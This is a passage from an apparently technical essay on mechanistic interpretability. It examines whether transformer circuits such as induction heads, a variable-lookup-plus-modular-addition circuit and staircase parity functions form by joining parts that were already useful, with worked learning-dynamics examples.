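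The measurements don't distinguish these possibilities. One could compare the directions that the previous-token heads wrote to the residual stream at step 8,500 with the directions the induction heads later used to form their keys. If ablating the shared directions at step 8,500 also damaged the phrase predictions, the previous-token heads would meet both historical conditions, but the induction heads still would not.

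### A circuit for nested brackets

In the same small model, what Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call the multigram circuit comes closer to joining two established parts. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket. Until about step 8,500, heads in both layers seem to have memorised simple multigrams independently. The first-layer heads then began to forget some of theirs and to support the second-layer heads, which specialised in more complex patterns such as brackets around a quotation.

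The researchers tested the link with path patching. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to a second-layer head that helps predict closing brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time of the expected change. At the end of training, it had little effect on brackets with nothing nested inside them, so the second-layer head depended on the first layer mainly for the harder cases. Composition scores between the two groups of heads also rose after step 8,500.

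This case meets the dependence condition, and both groups of heads were useful before the link. But the function of at least one first-layer head changed. At step 8,500 it helped to complete words like "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end it was involved in matching brackets, and those completions were no longer among the tokens that depended on it most. If the head's early function used none of the computation that it later passed to the second layer, the first-layer part did not exist before the link, even though the head did. The second-layer head may have met all the conditions, but a second-order circuit needs at least two parts that meet them.

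A task can also move from one head to another without the second head building on the first. Early in training, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end, a second-layer head did this, though it had shown no sign of doing so at the earlier checkpoint. The first-layer head still completed words that end in "ago", such as "Santiago". The second-layer head took over the task, but it did not necessarily use the first-layer head's output.

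### Finding the repeated name

The same questions apply to circuits that use induction heads as parts. The best studied of these is the GPT-2 small circuit for the task with Mary and John, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues called indirect object identification. Its induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* traces circuits at each checkpoint in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters to find when these kinds of head form. It scores the heads in those circuits for behaviours such as induction and name moving. Induction heads emerged soon after two billion tokens of training in most models. Name movers emerged between two and eight billion tokens, as the model began to answer correctly or just before. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens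 that already appeared in the text, emerged on a similar timescale. In Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they suppress the right one.

Induction heads thus seem to meet two of the conditions. They probably existed before the name movers, and Olsson and colleagues' ablations make it very likely that they were already useful on repeated text. The dependence condition also holds. At the checkpoints tested after the circuit had formed, the induction and duplicate-token heads generally accounted for more than 50 percent of the effect of all the heads that could influence the S-inhibition heads. The corresponding shares for the other links were also generally above 50 percent.

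The history of the other parts is much less clear. Nobody has described what the name movers do on ordinary text, so they may have had no use before the circuit formed. The study gives no separate starting date for the S-inhibition heads, and it tested the links only after all the kinds of head were in the circuit. The existing evidence fits new parts built on old induction heads at least as well as it fits a second-order circuit.

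The study's method of dating the heads adds some uncertainty. At each checkpoint, it summed the scores of the heads then in the circuit, so the total for induction could rise either because heads were learning induction or because heads that already performed it were joining the circuit. Tracking a fixed set of heads from the start would distinguish these two histories, but Pythia has only about four checkpoints between two and eight billion tokens.

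Later changes to a circuit are easier to interpret. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion, while other heads took over that function. If those heads had no earlier function, they were new parts added to an existing circuit, even if the circuit's first version was second-order.

Induction heads also help models complete the year in which a war ended. Pythia models learned this task immediately after their induction heads emerged. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. The close timing again fits an early use for induction heads, but it makes it hard to show that the other parts worked before they were connected.

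### Two lookups in a row

In two-hop induction, a model has to look up one token and use the result for a second lookup. If the context contains "key Ann" and "Ann Paris", the right continuation of "key" is "Paris". This task is close to that of the invented model, which finds a key's owner and then the owner's city, and it would be a natural place to find one induction circuit feeding another.

Musat and colleagues trained deep transformers with one head per layer on this task and recovered two different circuits that solve it. They described the weights as a sum of simple operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token that an earlier head retrieved, and then removed operations that the model could do without. The remaining circuits included a few operations that were not strictly necessary but made the model slightly more accurate by reducing attention to irrelevant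 tokens.

The analysis shows which operations the finished models need, but not whether a circuit for single lookups formed first. If a model were trained only on two-hop questions, such a circuit would have no obvious use of its own, as in the invented model without one-step questions. A better test would mix single and double lookups from the start and track the link between them throughout training.

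Some evidence suggests that induction circuits that share a part can help each other. Musat and colleagues also trained three-layer models with one head per layer on single lookups. An induction circuit can form from any two of the three heads, and the initial weights determined which pair formed one. The two circuits that used the first layer to attend to the previous token appeared to cooperate, while the one that used the second layer for this competed with both. The cooperating circuits share a head but are not composed, since neither takes the other's output as input.

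### Heads that turn into something else

Some induction heads in large models do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that repeats random sequences and also attends to the matching word when a text continues in another language. Another attends to earlier examples of the same pattern. When each line of text followed one of four templates, about 65 percent of its attention went to lines with the right template. The same heads perform both the simple and the abstract task, so the abstract behaviour could reuse an intact matching mechanism on richer inputs. But these results come from a trained model, so they don't rule out that the abstract behaviour came first.

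Function-vector heads are a clearer case of conversion. Their output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the antonym of a word, and can make the model perform that task in a prompt without examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with induction heads in 12 language models and found that many started as induction heads and changed later in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. That may well be true, but a head that stops doing induction to do something else has not kept its old function within a larger circuit. The induction head formed first and was useful, but the dependence condition cannot be met unless the new mechanism still uses an induction circuit's output.

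Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, followed a complete series of such changes in a small transformer. Each of three tasks assigned its own labels to the same 64 kinds of item. The model saw four items with their labels and had to label a new one, so it couldn't copy the answer and had to infer which task applied. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and its two attention layers had different roles after each:

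| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40 percent | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item |
| About 75 percent | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the new item |
| 100 percent | Combines each item with its label | Attends to the combined pairs |

The middle stage works better than guessing because the labels alone can rule out a wrong answer. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items share a label within a task, and no item has the same label in both. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears beside a different item in the examples, it can't be the answer. With K kinds of item and four examples, this happens with probability 4 / (K − 1). For K = 9, the model could rule out one label half the time and guess otherwise, for an accuracy of 75 percent.

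Each circuit was useful when it formed, but the final circuit doesn't seem to contain the earlier ones intact. Attention to the labels moved from the first layer to the second, and the first layer began to act like a previous-token head. With one head per layer, the new pattern had to replace the old one. In models with several heads, different heads could develop different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly. An early circuit could survive in these models and later be used by a new one, but Minegishi and colleagues' attention measurements don't show that this happened.

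A part can also survive intact and serve two circuits without linking them. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied a small transformer that first learned to use its context and later switched to a strategy that relied partly on memorised labels. The two strategies competed but shared subcircuits, and the first could emerge quickly only because the second was slowly developing at the same time.

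## How does a small transformer join two mechanisms?

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers, either written directly or assigned to variables earlier in the text. The model first learned to add, then learned to look up a variable's value and pass it to the same addition circuit. The two mechanisms clearly work together in the trained model, but only addition was ever useful without the other, so this is an extension of an existing circuit rather than a second-order circuit.

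### From a variable to a sum

All sums are modulo 59, so the count starts again at 0 after 58, and 42 + 19 is 2. Each number and each of the 12 variable names is a single token. A text consists of some assignments, a plus sign, two operands and an equals sign, and the model has to predict the next token. Random padding keeps the model from relying on fixed positions. Without the padding, a text might read "c 17 f 42 + f 19 =", which means that c is 17, f is 42, and the model should add f and 19.

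The model has one attention head in each layer and an MLP only in the second. It handles this text in five steps:

1. In the first layer, the head attends from each assigned number to the variable just before it. The position of 42 now also contains a copy of "f", and the position of 17 a copy of "c".
2. At the equals sign, the same head attends to the two operands, so the stream there also contains a copy of "f".
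3. In the second layer, the copy of "f" at the equals sign matches the copy at 42, and the head attends to 42. It also attends to 19, which is already a number.
4. The head adds a vector for 42 and a vector for 19 to the stream at the equals sign.
5. The MLP converts the total into a high logit for 2.

The lookup is a modified induction circuit. The second-layer head searches for a variable that the first layer fetched, rather than for the current token, and sends the result to the MLP instead of directly to the output.

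### Adding with waves

The MLP adds by a method that other researchers had already worked out. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave exact weights for a small network that adds modulo any number, and found that training arrives at nearly the same ones. Picture the numbers from 0 to 58 spaced evenly around a circle. Each neuron has a frequency k, and its input for the operands n and m is

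h(n, m) = cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where α and β are constants. Squaring h multiplies the two cosines together, and twice the product of two cosines is the cosine of the sum of their angles plus the cosine of the difference:

2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The first term on the right depends only on n + m. The neuron's output weights are another wave of the same frequency, so the neuron contributes cos(2πk(n + m − q)/59) to the score of each possible answer q. If the 29 frequencies contribute equally, every cosine is 1 for the right answer, which therefore scores 29. For any other answer, the cosines largely cancel and the score is −½. The unwanted terms, such as those with n − m, also largely cancel because their phases differ from neuron to neuron.

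Exoo and colleagues plotted one neuron's input for every pair of operands, and it matched the formula for k = 11 almost perfectly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how such neurons form. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. By the end of training, each neuron used a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The random initial weights largely determine which frequency comes to dominate the others in each neuron. Any one neuron gives a noisy signal, so the network needs many to identify the sum reliably. These neurons work in parallel, so the addition circuit is not itself second-order.

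*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and looks for the reason it does in the statistics of the training data.

### One addition circuit for both formats

The model has only one MLP, so the addition must happen there, with or without variables. But the MLP could have used different neurons for the two formats, so Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that enter it. Texts with the same underlying sum, such as "b 3 + b 4 =" and "+ 3 4 =", produced very similar vectors. In both formats, the vector was close to the sum of what the second-layer head writes for each number alone.

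They then removed the attention patterns from the calculation, added those two vectors together and fed the result straight into the MLP. This isolated circuit gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 (59 × 59) pairs, or 99.94 percent. The isolated circuit contains no information about where the numbers came from, and the full model gives the MLP nearly the same input either way, so a second addition circuit seems unnecessary.

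An even more direct test would be to retrain the model to give a wrong answer to one sum, such as 5 for 1 + 3, using only examples that state both numbers directly. If the model then also answered 5 for c + 3 when c is 1, the two formats would have to share the circuit.

The formats were easy to match in this task because 42 is the same token whether it appears as an operand or in an assignment. The second-layer head therefore writes nearly the same vector in both cases. Once the adder existed, the model only had to learn where to attend. Two circuits in a language model may represent the same information in different directions, and the model would then also have to learn to translate between them.

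### Sums that training left out

About 30 percent of the possible pairs never occurred in training in any form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 in texts where c is 1. The trained model correctly answered 99.4 percent of test sums with these missing pairs. Certain variables also never appeared in one of the two operand positions during training, so 14 + b might occur but never b + 14. The model correctly answered 99.6 percent of sums with variables in these new positions.

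The transformer's success on new pairs shows that the MLP learned a rule for addition. The lookup also works without training on each variable in each position, since the transformer succeeds on new positions.

Other training runs varied the data. To generalise to all sums of two given numbers, a model had to see at least a quarter or so of the possible pairs. To handle sums of two variables, it needed roughly one text with such a sum, or more, for every five texts without variables. So a working adder did not by itself make the model good at sums with variables. But both thresholds are for models after 30,000 training steps, and with less data the same abilities might only take longer to appear.

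### Addition first, lookup later

In the main training run, accuracy improved in three stages:

| Steps | What changed in the model | Which sums improved |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | The MLP learned to add | Two given numbers |
| 5,300–5,400 | The equals sign began to attend to variables, and each variable matched its own assignment | Most sums with variables |
| 14,500–16,000 | Attention to the variable b improved | Sums with b as the second operand |

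Exoo and colleagues tracked the parts with progress measures. One was the accuracy of the isolated addition circuit, which rose sharply in the first stage. Others recorded whether the attention scores matched each variable with itself and whether the equals sign attended to the right positions in each layer.

The second change happened within about a hundred steps. Just before it, the first-layer head at the equals sign attended only to operands that were numbers, and the second-layer scores barely distinguished a variable from the others. Afterward, the head attended to both operands, and each variable matched itself strongly. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to capture a change this fast. The German neuron gained its influence much more slowly, so links evidently form at different speeds.

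The late repair affected one of the combinations left out of training. The model had attended less to b than to other variables, so it often failed to find b's value when b was the second operand. No training text could reward the repair directly, so it must have been a side effect of weight changes that helped with other texts, or of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

The detailed timeline comes from a single run. A second run had the same two jumps at different times, and its troublesome variable was k, on the left of the sum.

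The model learned to add before it learned to look up variables, even though it has to look up a variable before it can add its value. Bietti's earlier work on a simplified transformer found a similar reversal inside the induction circuit, where the weights nearest the output formed first.

### What one gradient step can build

Exoo and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a working adder makes the lookup easier to learn. The theorem covers a single step of gradient descent on the second layer's attention in a simplified version of the model.

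Take the text "f 42 + f 19 =", with padding to bring it to 16 tokens. Before the step, the second-layer head at the equals sign gives a score of β to every number and another β to each operand position. The 19 is both, so it scores 2β, while 42 and the operand f score β each and everything else scores zero. If β is the natural logarithm of 16, about 85 percent of the attention goes to 19 and about 5 percent to 42. Call these shares ρ₁ and ρ₂. The adder squares its input, so its logits, apart from a common scale factor, are:

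- 38, which is 19 + 19: ρ₁² ≈ 0.72
- 2, which is 42 + 19: 2ρ₁ρ₂ ≈ 0.09
- 25, which is 42 + 42: ρ₂² ≈ 0.003

The model favours the wrong answer, 38, but the logit of the right answer grows by 2ρ₁, or about 1.7, per unit of extra attention to 42. Doubling a number gives the right answer only when the two numbers are equal. Averaged over all pairs, the terms for doubled numbers cancel out, which leaves a net push on the weights towards the assigned value.

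That value's position contains a copy of "f", and so does the equals sign. Increasing the attention therefore strengthens the match between the two copies. Averaged over texts with different variables, the main change to the weights is

Σ_v Φ₁e_v (Φ₁e_v + p_T)ᵀ

where Φ₁e_v is the first layer's copy of variable v and p_T is the vector that marks the last position. If a later text assigns several variables, this change adds 2 to the score of the right one and 1 to the scores of the others. The step also takes some attention away from 19 if it had more than half, which makes sense because the product of ρ₁ and ρ₂ is largest when they are equal.

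The argument depends on the adder, because without it the logits would contain no term for 42 + 19 and attending to 42 would not help. The theorem also assumes that the first layer already copies variables to the right places, so it explains how the last piece of the lookup could form once everything else works, but not how the first layer's part formed. It further assumes that each training text has exactly one assignment, that the vectors for different tokens and positions are perpendicular, and that the adder doesn't change during the step.

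The theorem's approximation is also poor at the size of the experiment. It requires the number of variables V to be much smaller than both the count of numbers N and the text length T, and its error bound includes the term V(1/N + 1/T), up to an unspecified constant. With V = 12, N = 59 and T = 16, that term is 0.95, about as large as the entries of the change, when it should be negligible compared with them. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the predicted direction of the change at this size, but the direction still looks right, since the trained model has this kind of matching.

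### Were the two parts learned independently?

Exoo and colleagues describe the two modules as "independently-learned" in their conclusion. This is right for addition. The model could add numbers it was given directly almost perfectly before it could use variables, and those sums were a large part of its training, so the adder meets both historical conditions for a constituent circuit.

The lookup meets neither condition, or at best part of one. Every training text ends in a sum, never in a variable's value alone. Without an adder, a lookup circuit would bring 42 and 19 to the equals sign, but the model couldn't add them. Guessing among 59 answers gives a loss of 5.9 bits, and knowing just one of the numbers barely reduces it, because the other can still make the sum almost anything. So the lookup could lower the loss only by supplying numbers to the adder.

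Some of the lookup existed before accuracy jumped. Near the end of the first stage, a probe on the residual stream at an assigned number's position could identify that number's variable about 80 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by guessing. But a head that spreads its attention over earlier tokens also brings in some information about the preceding variable, which a probe can detect even if the model doesn't use it. The training data also included sums with variables, so training may already have favored better copies because they helped the adder. The lookup has no use of its own under either explanation.

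This resembles the invented model that trains on questions about owners but never on questions about homes. There, the new part takes the old part's output, whereas in the addition model the new part runs first and supplies the old part's input.

A small change to the data could produce a real second-order circuit. If some texts ended with a bare variable and the right answer was its value, the lookup would be useful from the start and would write directly to the output. Researchers could then check whether the model first learned both tasks separately and later began to send looked-up values to the adder. They could also check whether the model joined the two mechanisms sooner than it does when it has to build the lookup from scratch.

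### When the task rewards lookup directly

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters on a task that rewards lookup by itself. Each program has 16 lines of assignments and a final line that queries one variable's value. The model may have to follow a chain of up to four steps to find the value. After "k = 8", "m = k" and "t = m", for example, the value of t is 8. The programs also contain irrelevant chains, so the model has to follow the right one.

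In the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12 percent. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, mostly because the model began answering with the number on the first line. This is often correct because long chains tend to start early in the program. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose above 99 percent as the model learned to follow chains.

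The researchers traced how a value travels through the network by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activity into the original run, one position and layer at a time. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in an early layer. Otherwise it moved along the chain, one assignment at a time, through attention heads in layers 6 to 9. The shortcut for the first line kept working to the end of training, but a similar one for the second line mattered only early in training.

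Wu, Geiger and Millière conclude that the final solution builds on the early shortcut instead of replacing it. This is true in that the shortcut survives and the new mechanism overrides it when its answer would be wrong. But the experiments don't show that the chain-following heads use anything from the shortcut. The two mechanisms seem to be parallel routes to the same answer rather than a second-order circuit.

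The chain-following mechanism has a more promising history. The parts needed for one-step programs appeared before those for longer chains. Some programs need only one step, so a circuit for that step is useful alone. A program that needs the second step also needs the first, so the parts for later steps are useful only with the earlier ones. This again looks like a new part added to an old one. However, one head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model may have partly reused a mechanism instead of building another.

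### Combining worked examples

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), an older study of modular arithmetic, also broke a task into skills. Each text follows a hidden rule z = ax + by modulo 29. The model sees examples of x, y and z and has to find z for a new pair (x, y). Suppose the rule is z = 2x + 3y, and one example shows that (1, 2) gives 8. The new pair (3, 6) is three times the old one, so the model can multiply 8 by three to get 24 without working out the rule. If another example shows that (1, 0) gives 2, the model can also add the two examples to find that (2, 2) gives 10.

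The first method needs multiplication, and the second also needs addition. He, Doshi and colleagues found that a two-layer model learned to multiply but could hardly add examples together. A four-layer model did both, relying on multiples when the text had few examples and on combinations when it had many.

Multiplication is therefore useful without addition, but even with ten examples that aren't multiples of one another, it covers only 281 of the 841 possible pairs, about a third. Addition without multiplication would help much less often, because the new pair would have to be a plain sum of earlier ones. So this task too seems to have one part that is useful alone and one that mostly needs the other.

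How these parts formed is unknown. The four-layer model switches between methods after training, as the text gets longer, so the switch doesn't show which skill formed first. He, Doshi and colleagues describe the model as first solving its training tasks and later combining the solutions. But when they trained models on more rules, the models that learned to handle new rules also got worse at the rules they had trained on. This suggests that a general method replaced the memorised solutions rather than incorporating them.

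### The highest digit first

The tasks in the studies so far had fairly clear parts. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shattered Compositionality* that a model may divide a task differently from the way people do. They trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, with each digit as a separate token. People start with the units and carry to the left, but the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, then the tens and the units. Having the models write the answer backwards, which should favour the human method, didn't change this order.

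A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so the model can learn something about the answer's thousands digit from a single input digit. But one number's units digit alone doesn't help predict the answer's units digit, because the other numbers make every result equally likely. It does help when combined with the amount carried. In a sum of two numbers, for example, if one units digit is 7 and nothing was carried, the answer must end in 7, 8 or 9. A model that has learned the higher digits has partly learned the carries, and can use them to start learning the lower digits.

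To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn most of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might only have added noise to training, so they also tried keeping the correct answers but giving no reward for the thousands digit. The error on each of the three lower digits stayed near 90 percent, the level of random guessing.

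Skills that form side by side can also interfere with each other. A model learning to compare two four-digit numbers temporarily got worse at pairs that differ only in the thousands digit while it was learning to recognise equal numbers by their matching digits. Models that sorted numbers sometimes swapped digits between the numbers. On specially built lists, these errors occurred in 6.6 percent of cases when two comparisons of digits gave opposite results and in 3.6 percent when they agreed.

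Zhao and colleagues measured only the models' answers and did not look for circuits. Their ablation of the training data therefore shows that the models had to learn the higher digits in order to learn the lower ones, but a second-order circuit needs a stronger dependence than that. The finished model might compute the units digit without using any of the components that produce the thousands digit. One could test this by ablating those components at the end of training and checking whether accuracy on the units digit falls.

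## Why would training join circuits that already work?

Gradient descent strengthens a link between two components whenever a slightly stronger link would lower the loss. If both components already work, strengthening even a very weak link can lower the loss, so the link can start to grow at once. If neither works yet, improving one of them hardly helps and learning stalls. This explains how a second-order circuit could form gradually, but not why the link in the German circuit grew when the model's predictions of the trigrams barely improved.

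### Two parts that need each other

The slow start in the three-number calculation about induction heads also occurs with just two numbers, x and y, whose product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − xy)², and gradient descent changes the numbers at these rates:

dx/dt = (1 − xy)y

dy/dt = (1 − xy)x

Each rate contains the other number as a factor. If both numbers are exactly zero, neither ever moves. If both start at 0.01, they develop like this:

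| Time | x and y | Product | Loss | Rate of change of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.297 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The loss falls by about 1 percent in the first two units of time and by 84 percent between times 4 and 5. A single number x trained on the loss ½(1 − x)² has no such plateau, because its rate of change equals the remaining error, 1 − x, which is largest at the start.

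Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, give a formula for this curve. If the two numbers start out equal, their product R follows

R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1)e^(−2pt))

where R₀ is the starting product and p is the share of training examples that need the skill (1 in the table). Starting both numbers ten times closer to zero lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units of time but leaves the rise from 10 to 90 percent just as fast. Making the skill ten times rarer stretches the whole curve tenfold.

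Nam and colleagues compared the formula with a real network that learned five parity tasks, which occurred at different frequencies. After they fitted one constant to the most frequent task, the formula predicted when the network would learn the other four. But their model starts with the correct function for each task and only has to scale it up, and no training example involves two tasks. So the comparison supports the shape of the curve but doesn't explain how a network finds the parts.

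Components in a real network are vectors rather than single numbers, but much the same happens. Let the target be a matrix abᵀ, fitted by the product xyᵀ of two learned vectors with a squared-error loss. Then

dx/dt = (b·y)a − |y|²x

The first term moves x towards its target a, but only to the extent that y already points along b. In many dimensions, a random y is almost perpendicular to b, so the second term dominates at first and shrinks x. The loss falls a little as the useless random parts of both vectors shrink, then stays nearly flat until the useful parts have grown. The plateau can be much shorter if the target consists of many such products, because random starting vectors are then more likely to overlap with some of them.

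Neel Nanda, who later supervised the German study, conjectured on similar grounds that phase transitions are inherent to composition. Early on, every part of a circuit is crude, so improving one part helps little. As one part improves, the gradients on the others grow, and the circuit forms faster and faster. Nanda also suggested that a large model's loss curve looks smooth because it is the sum of many small transitions that happen at different times. He labelled these ideas as speculation.

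The process may start with parts that form separately for other uses, as in a second-order circuit. Nanda argued that this can't be the full explanation, because a small transformer also learned to continue repeated stretches of otherwise random tokens. In that task, a head that copies the previous token is useless unless another head uses the copy. Nanda thought it more likely that the random initial weights already contain weak versions of the parts, which training then strengthens.

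The argument for a phase transition depends on the parts being weak when composition begins, so it doesn't apply to parts that training has already strengthened for other reasons.

### Two strong parts and a weak link

As an illustration, not a model of any particular network, suppose we add a link of strength w to the two-number example, so that the output is xwy. This is the same three-number product as before, in which a number had no plateau once the other two were fixed at 1. So if the parts x and y have both reached 1, the link can grow without a delay, and its growth depends only on how much error is left.

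In a language model, there may be very little left. Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens and already gives the right one a probability of p without the link. The link joins two fully working parts and adds w to the natural logarithm of the odds. With the loss measured in nats, the gradient on w is 1 minus the current probability of the right token. The table shows how long the link takes to grow from 0 to 1:

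| Probability before the link | Initial growth rate | Time to reach w = 1 | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.00 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 90 percent | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0.15 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 171 | 0.014 bits | 0.005 bits |

Each of these links grows fastest at the start, without a plateau, and then slows down. The better the model already predicts the token, the longer the link takes to form.

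This could help explain why the circuits joined so much faster in Exoo and colleagues' model, which already had a working adder, than in the German model. Exoo and colleagues' model still got most sums with variables wrong, so a working lookup could remove a lot of error. The German model already predicted the trigrams well when it began to rely on the German neuron.

However, the illustration doesn't completely fit the German result. If a link only adds to an existing prediction, the old route stays intact, so cutting the link would just bring back the old loss. In the real model, the trigram loss improved only marginally after the first phase transition, yet later in training, ablating the neuron more than doubled it. The ablated model was therefore worse at the trigrams than the early model was before the dependence formed. So training must also have weakened the old route or made it depend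 on the neuron.

### What could the German link be for?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the link reduces interference between n-grams in superposition, because unrelated text can partly activate the detector for a German n-gram.

A rough calculation shows how a language signal could help. A layer of Pythia 70M has about 2,000 neurons. If features are random directions in a space of that size, two of them typically overlap by about 0.022. With 100 other features active at full strength, the interference on any one detector is typically √100 × 0.022, or 0.22. A detector that responds to inputs above 0.5 would then misfire on about 1.3 percent of tokens. If a language signal lowered the detector's input by 1 whenever the text isn't German, the interference would have to exceed 1.5 to cause a misfire, which would practically never happen.

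The detector works as before on German text, so the trigram loss stays flat. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that rearrange a model's internal mechanisms this way may be a different kind of circuit from those that lower the loss directly, and may not form in phase transitions.

Weight decay could also produce the link, even if the link has no benefit for predictions anywhere. Suppose an old route contributes r to a prediction and the German neuron contributes w, and the two should add up to 1. With a weight-decay penalty of strength λ, the training objective is

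½(1 − r − w)² + (λ/2)(r² + w²)

The penalty is smaller when two routes share the work. It is proportional to 1 if r is 1 and w is 0, but only to ½ if both are ½. Subtracting the two gradients shows how quickly training moves towards equal shares:

d(r − w)/dt = −λ(r − w)

If λ is 0.01, the difference takes 69 units of time to halve, whereas the model corrects an error in the sum within about one unit. The prediction hardly changes while its dependence on the neuron grows slowly from nothing to about half. Ablating the neuron at the end would also do more damage than undoing an improvement, as it did in the real model. This requires two redundant signals, which is plausible here because the first two tokens of a German trigram are often enough to identify the language.

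The choice of trigrams could also have produced some of the pattern. If small random changes during training make some n-grams more dependent on the neuron and others less, those that end up most dependent on it will show a rising curve on average, while a random selection might show no trend. The choice also left out n-grams that the trained model still predicts poorly, where the link had more error to remove and might have lowered the loss noticeably.

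To separate these explanations, researchers could take the model at checkpoint 20, before it relies on the neuron, and continue training several copies under different conditions. They would also need a set of trigrams chosen at checkpoint 20, without regard to what the model does with them later. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Training without weight decay | Training on German text only | Trigrams chosen at checkpoint 20 |
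|---|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Dependence grows | Little or no growth | Dependence grows |
| Weight decay | Little or no growth | Dependence grows | Dependence grows |
| Selection | Growth only in trigrams chosen afterwards | Growth only in trigrams chosen afterwards | No growth on average |

Training on German text alone would be a useful test because a signal that distinguishes German from other languages would have no use there. More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case removing one cause would slow the growth without stopping it. Nobody appears to have run these experiments.

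### Early features that make later ones learnable

Joining parts can also matter a great deal for the loss. In some tasks, a network can learn a complex function only because it has already learned simpler ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

With 30 inputs in total, a five-layer network learned this staircase to almost zero error, picking up the terms from shortest to longest. The same network with the same settings learned nothing useful when trained on only the last term, which is a parity function of ten inputs.

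Each term of the staircase is useful by itself and brings the next one within reach. For example, a neuron that squares its input can combine the feature x₁ with the input x₂:

(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂

Once the network has x₁x₂, it only needs to find x₃ to build the next term. Like Dong's parity task, the ten-input product alone has no such intermediate steps.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn such functions in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely, that every neuron squares its input, and that training adjusts one neuron at a time, layer by layer. The experiment used ordinary neurons and trained all layers together, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the last two assumptions.

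Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to functions with missing steps. A function's leap, L, is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that with d inputs, training takes roughly d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, a four-term staircase (L = 1) would take on the order of a hundred steps, and a single product of four inputs (L = 4) about a million.

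The definition also covers a function in which two established parts come together:

x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆

The first two terms add three new inputs each and the last adds none, so the leap is 3 and training should take about 10,000 steps. Without the two shorter terms, the leap would be 6 and training would take about ten billion steps. So under this conjecture, nearly all the training steps go to finding the parts rather than combining them. But the leap depends only on which inputs the network has found, not on whether it multiplies the two existing products or builds the long one from scratch using the same six inputs.

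The proof covers a narrower class of functions and assumes normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time. It establishes the sequence of plateaus and drops only when the leaps grow larger during training. Simulations and matching lower bounds for a related class of learning methods support the broader claim.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on almost the same kind of function. Two of its tasks were to find the parity of x₁ and x₂ and the parity of x₃ and x₄, and a third was to find the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the other two, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the domino effect. In a control experiment, the third task used four different inputs, x₅ to x₈, and the network took much longer to learn it. So the simpler tasks helped the network learn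 the third, which didn't come later only because it was harder.

This is weaker evidence for composition than it seems, because the answer to one task could not be an input to another. The network had a single layer of 50 hidden neurons, and all three answers came directly from that layer. The help must have come through hidden neurons that the tasks shared, perhaps because those neurons had already picked out the four relevant inputs.

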